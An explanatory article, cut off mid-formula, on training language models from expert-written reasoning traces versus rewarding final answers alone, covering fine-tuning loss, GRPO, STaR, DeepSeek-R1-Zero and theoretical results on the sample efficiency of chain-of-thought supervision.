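# Training AI on experts' written reasoning instead of final answers alone

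## What a reasoning trace is and how a model learns from one

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it can answer immediately or first write out steps that lead to an answer. A reasoning trace consists of these written steps and the final answer, whether a person or a model wrote them. An expert trace is one written by a person skilled in the subject.

Developers who want a model to reason well can give it traces to imitate, reward it for correct final answers regardless of the reasoning before them, or have people grade each step. These methods require very different amounts of human work. They also treat the same reasoning differently, as a simple arithmetic problem shows.

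If three pens cost 2 pounds, a sound trace for the price of 12 pens counts the groups of three and then prices them: 12 / 3 = 4, and 4 × 2 = 8. Suppose a model instead writes only 12 − 4 = 8, which we'll call the lucky trace. The answer is right, but the working makes no sense without a reason for the 4. The model could have justified it by treating each pen as costing 1 pound with every third pen free, so that 4 of the 12 are free, but it didn't. The same subtraction for 15 pens gives 11 pounds, but the correct price is 10.

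### Why writing the steps can help

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. In their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) write the probability of a text as the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. So a model that writes the sound trace predicts its final 8 from text that ends in "4 × 2 =", while a model that answers directly has to predict the 8 from the question alone.

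Current language models are mostly transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers, and one pass through those layers yields one token. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) treat such a pass as a circuit of constant depth. A longer question makes the circuit wider but not deeper. Depth grows only when the model produces a token and takes it back in as input, so a trace of 200 tokens means 200 passes in a row, each able to build on the last. They prove that replacing the trace with filler tokens, or with anything else that does not depend on its content, limits accuracy to what a fixed-depth circuit could achieve on that task. This holds for every transformer, regardless of how it was trained.

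To test this, He and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply long sequences of elements from a finite group, a task for which the limit of a single pass is known. Models that wrote down the running product solved every length, but erasing the running products reduced their accuracy to chance. On two sets of competition mathematics, MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the trace lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by between 0.52 and 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody knows the best a single pass could do on those sets, so the drop is evidence of how heavily these models rely on their traces, but not of the architecture's limit. Shuffling the sentences of a finished trace did no harm, which makes sense because the serial work is already done and the last pass only has to read off the answer.

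An older result is easier to interpret. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with written solutions. The model solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained on the full solutions, but only 5.2% when trained to output just the final answer.

Steps do not help on every task, though. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports gains only on benchmarks that call for sequential computation, and none on tasks that a shallow parallel computation can solve. The pens question is so short that a large current model can very likely answer it in a single pass. The argument from depth requires only that later tokens build on earlier ones, so it does not settle who should write the steps or whether a person could read them.

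The order of writing matters for the same reason. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Putting on the Thinking Hats*, a survey of training on reasoning traces, distinguish models that reason and then answer from models that answer and then explain. Answering first is quicker, and a mistake in the explanation can't make the answer wrong. But the model loses the chance to break the problem into parts, because it has already written the 8 when it starts to explain.

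### Imitating the expert's text

The most direct way to use an expert trace is fine-tuning: developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further to predict the trace, token by token. Let x be the question and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ the tokens of the trace. The training minimizes the loss

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the model assigns. In words: go through the trace one token at a time, take the probability the model gave to the token the expert actually wrote, take its logarithm, add these up and flip the sign. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss (with natural logarithms). One to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training nudges the model's parameters so that the sum shrinks. As Xiao and Zhu explain, the question's own tokens add nothing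 to the loss, since the aim is to produce the trace and not to predict the question.

In the pens example, the loss falls as the model assigns more probability to "/" after "12", then to "3", and so on to the 8. The lucky trace doesn't enter the loss directly, because no expert wrote it. It still becomes less likely, because the probabilities at each position add up to one, so raising the probability of "/" takes probability from other tokens, including "−". But a correct alternative, such as pricing one pen at two thirds of a pound and multiplying by 12, becomes less likely in the same way. And if a careless contractor had put 12 − 4 = 8 into the training set, the model would learn to copy it just as readily.

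The formula weights every token equally. The word "so" counts as much as the digit that the whole calculation depends on. The earlier tokens in each term are always the expert's, even where the model would have written something else on its own.

### Rewarding the answer and grading the steps

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at a question. Each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely. The simplest version uses the same log-probabilities as the loss above, multiplied by the reward. Any procedure that outputs a number can provide the reward.

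The easiest such procedure to run compares the final answer with an answer key. Under this answer-only reward, both pens traces earn full marks. Real models do produce traces that reach the right answer by luck. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) give an example, deliberately chosen as a bad one, from a model they had trained on answers alone. The problem is to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly computed 6 masks a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are 2 days in a day, multiplied 6 by 2, and got 12, which is correct.

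Answer-only reward can also penalize correct steps. A third attempt at the pens problem might calculate 12 / 3 = 4, then 4 × 2 = 6. The attempt gets no reward, and training makes both steps less likely, even though the first was correct. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The whole attempt gets a single score, so the learning procedure needs many attempts to identify which step was wrong.

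Grading each step deals with both cases. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's attempt, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. They defined this as a step that states something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before the mark count as correct, and the marked step and all later ones count as incorrect. The lucky trace fails at its first step. The attempt that ends in 6 gets credit for its first step, 12 / 3 = 4, and fails at the second step.

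Reasoning traces also make it possible to measure trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step. This can't be measured from an answer key alone. If a model answers two questions correctly but its reasoning on one of them contains a wrong step, its trace error is 50%.

People cannot grade every attempt in a long training run, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how good an attempt is. An answer grader is a reward model trained on labels that record only whether the final answer was right, so both pens traces enter its training data as correct. If the labels come from people who checked the steps, the reward model is a step grader and can score each step of a new attempt without a person checking it.

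Uesato and colleagues also class imitation of full solutions as step supervision, because the text the model imitates contains the steps. The training signal covers the intermediate reasoning whether it comes from examples of the steps or judgments of them.

### Who the expert is

Discussions of "expert" supervision often conflate writing a reasoning trace from scratch with grading the steps of one the model wrote. Uesato and colleagues' annotators did the latter for 1,560 model solutions, producing 9,856 step labels. A trace written by a person can contain a route to the answer that the model would never have found. Grading is limited to what the model has already produced, but it has the advantage of identifying the model's own mistakes.

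A stronger model can also write the traces. Training one model on another's text is called distillation, and it is common because writing by hand is expensive; Xiao and Zhu remark that most research groups cannot afford to collect such data from people. Much research calls these traces "expert" too. According to *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the Chinese company DeepSeek's systems, the company fine-tuned its V3 model on a set of 1.5 million examples, and the reasoning part of the set came from "expert models", variants of its own reasoning model R1. Uesato and colleagues use "expert policy" and "expert samples" to refer to the best of the model's own attempts after a search. The subtitle of *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), "From Expert Trajectories to Step-wise Reasoning", does not indicate whether a person or a program wrote the trajectories.

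The distinction matters because findings about one kind of writer may not carry over to another. Even two models write differently. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compares traces by DeepSeek-R1 and by gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, as training material for the same smaller model. Steps that propose something new to try made up 33.3% of the DeepSeek traces and 22.5% of the OpenAI ones. A result from distillation is therefore weak evidence about the effect of training on a mathematician's or a lawyer's written reasoning, unless somebody has checked that it carries over.

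### From highlighted phrases to written solutions

Researchers were collecting people's reasons along with their answers before today's language models existed. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) trained a program to sort film reviews into positive and negative. An annotator highlighted the phrases that justified each verdict. The researchers then made copies of each review with a highlighted phrase deleted, and trained the program to be less sure about the copy than about the original. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting roughly doubled the annotation time for three of the four people they timed, and more than quadrupled it for the other. The highlighted phrases were evidence for a verdict, not steps toward one. Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) collected written steps in *Program Induction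 by Rationale Generation*. They gathered about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with written rationales, a third of them from exam-preparation material and the rest from crowdworkers who wrote variations. Their system chose the right option 36.4% of the time, while standard models trained on the same rationales scored about 20%, which is chance with five options. That gap reflects the system's design, which turned each rationale into a small program. But the researchers report that their own system failed to learn the task at all without the rationales.

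Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI judged the algebra set too repetitive and its written solutions too poorly checked, and built GSM8K partly in response. It has 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems. Each takes 2 to 8 steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all, so the "experts" who wrote the solutions needed to be little more than careful adults. Freelance contractors wrote the first thousand problems and solutions, and the data company Surge AI organized the rest. Writers were told to explain their work as fully as possible, in their own style. Other workers then solved every problem from scratch, and the team fixed or discarded those where the answers disagreed. In a second check on a smaller sample, answers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems.

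Those checks compared only final answers, so a solution could pass despite a wrong step if its answer was correct. The same problem arose when Cobbe and colleagues trained an answer grader on the dataset. They had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem and labeled each solution by its final answer alone. They note that some solutions reached the right number through flawed reasoning. Those solutions went into the grader's training data as correct.

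## The baseline: rewarding only the final answer

Expert traces are expensive, so training on them is worthwhile only if it works better than rewarding final answers alone, which requires no traces. To reward final answers, developers supply questions with known answers and a program that checks the model's answers against them. The model produces all the reasoning itself. Researchers usually call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

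### One training round

In each round, the model attempts one question several times, say eight, and writes a reasoning trace each time. The attempts differ because the software picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. A program then checks the final answers. In mathematics it compares them with a key, and in programming it runs the code against tests. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

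A reward of 1 means little on a question the model always gets right and a lot on one it usually gets wrong. The method therefore converts each reward into an advantage, which compares the attempt with the rest of its group:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's reward, m is the group's mean reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose two of eight attempts at the pens problem reach the correct answer, 8. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √[(2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8] = √0.1875, or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each incorrect one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

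Training then multiplies each trace's log-probability by its advantage and adjusts the model's parameters to increase the total. This treats a correct attempt much like an expert's trace in fine-tuning, but counted 1.73 times, and makes an incorrect attempt less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the lucky trace gets the same 1.73 as a sound one, and a correct first step in a failed attempt gets −0.58.

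The full formula also limits how much the model changes in two ways. It stops rewarding a trace for becoming more likely once its probability has risen by a set proportion, and it penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

DeepSeek introduced this procedure in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network to predict from an unfinished trace how much reward it will earn. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that this network is usually about as large as the model itself, and that prediction is hard when the only reward comes at the end and the model may later revise what it wrote. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which roughly halves the memory and computation, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026).

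### When every attempt fails

The advantages in a group of eight depend on how many attempts succeed:

| Correct attempts | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a correct answer most strongly when the other seven attempts fail. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026), a paper on training models that take both images and text, describes a variant that subtracts the mean but skips the division, so that some questions can keep more weight than others.

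In the top row of the table, every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0, and the formula as written gives 0/0. The version in *DemoPSD* (2026) adds a small constant to the standard deviation, which makes every advantage exactly 0. The eight traces then have no effect, even if one was a single mistake away from the right answer and the other seven were far off. Only the penalty for drifting still affects the model, and it carries no information about the question.

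Eight successes also produce zeros, but the model has little left to learn from those questions. Developers can avoid wasting updates on groups whose attempts all receive the same reward. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) resamples the equal-reward groups, except in its right-or-wrong comparison run, where resampling would have hidden the stall that the run was meant to show. Neither approach helps the model learn from questions it always fails.

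### STaR: keeping the traces that worked

Training a model on its own successful reasoning is older than GRPO. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and about ten worked examples. They had the model write reasoning for thousands of questions, then fine-tuned the original model on the traces that reached the right answer. The fine-tuned model then wrote the next batch. They note that this approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. STaR discards failed traces, whereas GRPO makes them less likely.

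STaR scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The same model trained to output only answers scored 60.0%, and a GPT-3 model thirty times its size, also trained on answers, scored 73.0%. On the GSM8K arithmetic problems, STaR scored 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for training on answers alone.

Cobbe and colleagues' model of the same size had scored 20.6% after training on people's written solutions. The two base models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small model learned more from people's solutions than from its own successful ones. One likely reason is that STaR had usable traces for only 28.7% of the training problems, while the human solutions covered all of them.

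Zelikman and colleagues also ran into the all-failures problem. Their loop stopped improving once the model solved no new problems. To get around this, they showed the model the correct answer, had it write reasoning that led there, and trained it on that reasoning as if it had been written without the hint. This raised the CommonsenseQA score from 68.8% to 72.5%, but the GSM8K score only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

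Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations of CommonsenseQA answers. The raters were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's explanations to human-written ones from an earlier dataset. The researchers took the result as a sign of how hard it is to get good explanations from people, not as evidence that the model reasoned as well as a person. That difficulty matters for anyone planning to pay for expert traces.

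STaR remains a point of comparison. *EpiCaR* (2026) treats it as the main example of training that puts accuracy first, often greatly worsening calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

### What OpenAI's researchers said about o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), credits large-scale reinforcement learning. In a recorded talk the next month, also titled *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), the OpenAI researcher Giambattista Parascandolo explained that the company had not just collected suitable traces because "people don't really write down their inner monologue anywhere". OpenAI hoped the model would develop its own way of reasoning instead.

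In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman recalled that a model from the project outscored every system the team had built specifically for mathematics. When the model got stuck, it would write that something was wrong and step back to look for another approach. Brown drew a comparison with AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go. AlphaGo began by learning from human games, but its successor AlphaZero learned without any and ended up much stronger.

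These are recollections and analogies, not measured comparisons of human-written and model-written traces. OpenAI also didn't disclose what it rewarded o1 for. *o1 a technical primer* sets out four hypotheses, one of which involves grading intermediate steps. So o1 is evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason, but we can't count it as a success for answer-only reward.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

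The public evidence came in January 2025, when DeepSeek described a model called R1-Zero. *Nature* published the work that September. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained on web pages and e-books, and applied reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on traces. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. DeepSeek instructed the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, with markers around each. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to following this format, and it did not depend on what the reasoning said.

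On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the majority answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The traces also grew longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common as at the start, although no one had given the model examples of self-correction to imitate. "Wait" was almost absent early on and surged after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum trace length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length both jumped, so some of the late improvement may come from the higher limit. The run took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000, on top of the cost of the base model.

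### Do human traces limit exploration?

DeepSeek deliberately skipped the imitation stage. *DeepSeek-R1* hypothesizes that human reasoning patterns may limit what a model explores. The paper argues that a model that copies people can't do better than the examples it copies, and that the solutions people write often leave out the reflection and checking a model would need to learn.

The second reason resembles Parascandolo's remark about inner monologues. It is a good objection to the solutions people normally publish, which are cleaned up for readers, but a weaker one to traces in which an expert deliberately records false starts and checks.

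The first reason applies only when imitation is the only training method. A developer can fine-tune on expert traces and then switch to reinforcement learning, which has no such ceiling. Imitation could still make the model's attempts too similar before the switch, because imitating one solution makes other correct ones less likely.

R1-Zero's scores show that a strong model can do without expert traces at this stage. To find out whether such traces would have hurt, researchers would need to train the same base model on expert traces first, put it through the same reinforcement learning, and compare its scores with R1-Zero's.

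R1-Zero had some exposure to human reasoning too. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base, the model it was built from, was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. To check whether text from reasoning models explained the result, the company repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. Leaked o1 traces are therefore an unlikely explanation, but human-written mathematics could still have contributed, because Qwen2-Math was trained on it too.

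Unfamiliar reasoning isn't necessarily better. Lightman recalls that while the team was preparing o1 for a programming olympiad, the model kept using a strange method for one problem. Colleagues who knew competitive programming tried to work out why. Lightman guessed that the model hadn't learned the usual solution and had tried other methods until one worked.

### Why the released model began with curated traces

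R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. The model was also weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore began training the released model, R1, on a small set of curated traces, numbering in the thousands.

R1-Zero, not experts, produced the reasoning in the curated set. DeepSeek kept traces that were readable and had correct answers. Annotators rewrote some in a more natural, conversational style, a language model followed their examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek says it did this mainly to make the product pleasant to use. We can therefore learn little from the set about the value of reasoning that experts write themselves.

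Fine-tuning V3-Base on this set produced a model that followed instructions far better than R1-Zero, scoring 71.7% against 46.6% on a standard test. But it scored only 59.0% on the AIME, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%, a drop that DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the set. Reinforcement learning then raised the AIME score to 74.0%. This stage included a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced coding accuracy in a separate experiment on a smaller model.

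DeepSeek then collected about 600,000 reasoning traces from the improved model, keeping only those with correct answers, much as STaR had done. It added 200,000 examples of other kinds, fine-tuned again and finished with more reinforcement learning. The final R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad it scored 78.8%, below R1-Zero's 88.1%. Making the reasoning readable may have lowered that score, but the two models differ in too many stages of training to attribute the gap to any one of them.

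DeepSeek also compared reinforcement learning with distillation on a 32-billion-parameter model. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on the AIME. The same base model scored 72.6% after being trained to imitate R1's traces. So at that size, imitating a better reasoner worked much better than trial and error, though the reasoner was another model rather than a human expert.

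### Where the method stands in late 2026

Researchers now treat answer-only reward as the ordinary way to train a model to reason. *DemoPSD* calls a 0-or-1 reward on the final answer the standard setup. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) calls GRPO a natural default and lists unit tests, answer matching, theorem provers and software verification tools as the checkers people pair with it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* extended the method to search, training a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool.

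Because rewarding only the final answer is the default, it is also the method researchers try to improve on. *DemoPSD* calls it a fundamental limitation that the reward does not show which tokens helped, which is the credit assignment problem again.

DeepSeek published the settings and costs of R1's training and described how it assembled the training data. It also reported that it had tried step graders but ran into too many practical problems. OpenAI described o1's training only in general terms. We can't learn what companies leave out about their current models from the research papers of 2026, or from high scores, since more than one kind of training could produce those scores.

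### A checkable answer and occasional success

*DeepSeek-R1* credits its results to hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power, and plays down large-scale human annotation. A model can practice only on questions the checker can grade, so the answers to DeepSeek's 26,000 mathematics questions are all numbers, expressions or equations. The company left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

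For helpfulness, DeepSeek used a learned reward model, and in one experiment the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The company used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. Where it had no reliable signal, it went back to paying people to create training examples.

The answer should also be hard to guess. If a model picks at random among five options, eight attempts have an 83% chance of including at least one correct answer, and training will then reinforce whatever reasoning came before it. Zelikman and colleagues had a similar problem when they sampled more varied attempts to find more correct answers. They also collected more bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

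The model must also succeed sometimes. GPT-2 was too weak for STaR to get started even on arithmetic. DeepSeek's early trials with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Qwen2-Math-7B did improve. It was already specialized for mathematics, so it probably solved more problems to begin with.

If the model solves a problem with probability p on each try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which researchers call pass@k. At p = 1%, a group of eight contains a success only 7.7% of the time, so the model learns nothing from about twelve groups in thirteen. Doubling the group to 16 raises the chance to 14.9%. Even the finished R1, which solved 79.8% of AIME problems on a single try, solved only 90.0% when given 64 tries. On the remaining 10%, all 16 tries in a group would very probably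 fail.

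## When supervising the steps should help, in theory

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right half the time, and any wrong step makes the answer wrong. The chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that a group of 32 attempts contains at least one success is 1 − (1023/1024)^32, or about 3%. In the other 97% of groups, every reward is zero, so the model learns nothing from them in answer-only training.

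Now suppose a grader marks the first wrong step in each attempt. On average, 16 of the 32 attempts get the first step right, 8 get the first two right, and 4 get the first three right. The grader therefore judges the first step 32 times, the second 16 times, and the third 8 times, making about 64 judgments across all steps. Few of these are about later steps, because only about one attempt in 32 reaches the sixth step without a mistake. But training on the early judgments makes the early steps more reliable, so the next group of attempts gets further.

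The advantage of checking each step grows with the length of the problem. If a model could have each step checked before going on, it would need an average of two tries per step, or 20 for a ten-step problem. If only the final answer were checked, it would need an average of 1,024 complete attempts to find one success. An eleventh step would raise these averages to 22 tries and 2,048 complete attempts.

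Small improvements in the model change the picture quickly:

| Chance that each step is right | Chance that all ten are right | Chance of a success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 18% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 60% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 97% |
| 90% | 34.9% | over 99.9% |

So the same question can be useless for training one model on final answers but good practice for a slightly better one. Real attempts differ from this simple example in two ways. Models such as R1-Zero sometimes notice and repair a mistake, which improves the odds of a correct answer. Steps also differ in difficulty, so one step that a model almost never gets right can ruin its attempts even if the other nine are easy.

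### How answer-only reward assigns credit

Given enough attempts, answer-only training can still reinforce the steps that helped, because useful steps appear more often in successful attempts. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the strength of training's push toward a step as proportional to p(1 − p)Δ, where p is the share of attempts that contain the step and Δ is the success rate of attempts with the step minus that of attempts without it.

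If the model never takes the step, p and the push are both 0. If it takes the step in 1% of attempts, the push is about 1/25 as strong as it would be at 50%. In the ten-step problem, getting the first step right raises the chance of success from 0 to 1 in 512, so Δ is about 0.002. A grader who rewards the first step directly raises Δ to 1, 512 times as large.

### What a trace adds to an answer

An expert trace shows all ten correct steps, even those the model would never try. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) ask how many examples this saves. In their mathematical model, a fixed rule reads the text so far and outputs the next token. Applying the rule T times produces a trace, and the last token is the answer. The learner has a class of candidate rules that includes the true one. It trains on questions with either the answers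 alone or the full traces, and is tested only on its answers.

The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the class is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a rule to match every possible pattern of yes-or-no outputs. For a given accuracy, the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to d × log T with full traces, and to d × T with answers alone. Joshi and colleagues also construct classes for which learning from answers alone does require a number of examples proportional to d × T. For every learning method, these classes contain a true rule on which the method will probably get at least a quarter of the answers wrong if it has fewer than dT/2 question-and-answer pairs.

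Traces help because a trace of T steps contains T examples of the rule being applied, each with its input. The answer alone doesn't show the text the rule was applied to at the later steps. With two possible tokens, for example, the nine tokens before the tenth could form any of 512 sequences.

Later work sharpened both figures. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, removed the log T, so learning from thousand-step traces need not take more examples than learning from ten-step ones. For answers alone, they showed that the number of examples needed can grow with T at almost any rate from not at all to proportionally, depending on the class, so a long chain does not prove that learning from answers will be inefficient. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) showed that learning whole traces takes no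 more examples, in general, than learning to predict a single token, though by a method too slow to use. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reached the same efficiency for two-token vocabularies with a simple method that trains several predictors on random resamples of the traces and has them vote on each token.

These results are stated in numbers of traces, not hours of work, and an expert needs much longer to write a thousand-step trace than a ten-step one. They also assume that each question has one correct trace, which records everything the rule did. Hanneke and colleagues point out that a theorem can have several valid proofs, and two experts will rarely write the same reasoning.

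Supervising the steps is not guaranteed to save examples if the class contains a finite number N of rules, because log N then sets the number of examples needed for both kinds of data. Language models technically fall under this case, since their parameters fit in a finite memory. But their log N is in the billions, so this guarantee on the number of examples is of little practical use.

### Parity: easy with running totals, hard from answers

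A string of zeros and ones has odd parity if it contains an odd number of ones. Parity is easy to compute by tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. For 1 0 1 1 0, the results are odd, odd, even, odd, odd, and each step needs only the previous result and the next digit.

Learning parity from answers alone is much harder, particularly when only some positions count and the learner doesn't know which. Suppose positions 1, 4 and 6 count and the learner has found only 1 and 4. Its predictions are correct whenever the digit at position 6 is 0, which is half the time, no better than random guessing. Its score therefore doesn't improve until it finds the last position. Neural networks learn by gradients, adjusting their parameters in whatever direction slightly improves the score, but here no small change improves it.

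Kim and Suzuki (2024) prove a version of this in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. They consider strings in which a fixed proportion of the positions count toward the answer. If training uses only final answers and the gradients contain tiny worst-case errors, no gradient method can reliably learn a randomly chosen target in a number of updates polynomial in the string's length. But a simplified one-layer transformer learns it in a single update if the training data include intermediate parities, which combine the relevant digits two at a time.

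If the answer is the parity of 32 out of 64 digits, there are about 1.8 × 10^18 possible sets of positions. The intermediate parities split the task into 31 steps, each of which combines two earlier entries. At each step the learner has to choose from at most 4,371 pairs, and it can check each choice against a known result.

The answers alone contain enough information to identify the relevant positions. Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations, can find them from a number of examples roughly proportional to the string's length. Kim and Suzuki also note that neural networks can in principle learn parity efficiently in other ways, so their barrier applies to training that follows an averaged gradient. The intermediate parities reduce the search for the relevant positions. Even when every position counts and no search is needed, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization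 in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better learning guarantee for transformers with intermediate steps than without them.

Joshi and colleagues find the same split for another rule, which computes each new bit by comparing a weighted sum of the last d bits with a threshold. Linear programming, a standard and fast technique, can find suitable weights from traces. With answers alone, on the order of d² examples are enough in principle, however long the trace, but no algorithm can find a good rule in polynomial time. This last result assumes that certain circuits are hard to learn, which is unproved but would follow from several common assumptions in cryptography. The researchers consider this computational gap perhaps the biggest advantage of training on traces.

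A modest number of traces may be enough to get past the barrier. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes transformers trained to compute the parity of 50 bits from a mixture of short examples and long, step-by-step ones. When the long examples were scarce, imitation alone failed on new strings, but adding GRPO afterward, with a reward for the final token, worked better. The formula from Kong and colleagues may explain this result, because the rare demonstrations raise p above zero and reinforcement learning can then improve the model from there.

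### How many answers a trace is worth

Some traces help far more than others. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure how quickly examples expose a wrong rule. A rule that gives the wrong answer to 1% of questions matches each randomly chosen question-and-answer pair with probability 0.99, so it takes 688 pairs to bring the chance that it matches them all below 1 in 1,000. If the rule's full trace differs from the true one on half of all questions, it matches each trace with probability 0.5, and ten traces are enough.

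The general formula covers every rule that errs on more than a share ε of questions. Among these, find the one that is hardest to expose, and let q be the probability that it matches the true rule's trace and answer on a random question. The chain-of-thought information is

I(ε) = −log q

With N candidate rules, the learner needs at most

m = [log N + log(1/δ)] / I(ε)

traces to bring its error down to ε with probability 1 − δ. For answers alone, ε takes the place of I(ε). The ratio I(ε)/ε is therefore roughly the number of answers that one trace is worth.

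In the pens problem, the answer 8 also fits a rule that always subtracts 4. The sound trace adds information by ruling out that rule.

Altabaa and colleagues tested the formula on simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between a few states. The answer was whether the machine accepted the string, and the trace listed the states it passed through. For strings of ten symbols, the formula predicted that a trace would be worth about 600 answers. In simulations, traces cut the number of examples needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. For the threshold rule, with a window of 8 bits and 16 steps, the formula predicted a factor of 6 and the simulations gave about 5. Revealing more of the machine's path always helped, but with diminishing returns, which is encouraging for experts who can't write down everything.

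A trace doesn't help if it is unrelated to how the answer was produced. In theory, traces never increase the number of examples needed if some candidate rule can reproduce them, but they can do harm if none can. In the extreme case, one candidate rule gets every answer right, but no candidate matches any trace. All the candidates then fit the traces equally badly, so a learner that chooses a rule by how well it fits the traces might pick any of them. An expert who relies on a mental picture, or who skips steps that the model needs, could create a milder version of this problem.

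### The opposing theorem

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares two learners that have the same fixed collection of attempts, one given a reward for every step and the other given only the total. Under a condition on the data, the learner given only the total needs at most a polynomial factor more attempts, where the polynomial is in the number of steps.

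Their method fits step rewards that add up to each attempt's observed total, then passes them to any algorithm that takes step rewards as input. Similarly, a relay team's time doesn't show who ran slowly, but a coach can find out by comparing the times of different teams that share runners. Attempts at a problem can be compared in this way when they pass through the same intermediate position but have different beginnings and endings.

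The error in estimating how well a given strategy would do is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √[C × log(N/δ) / n]

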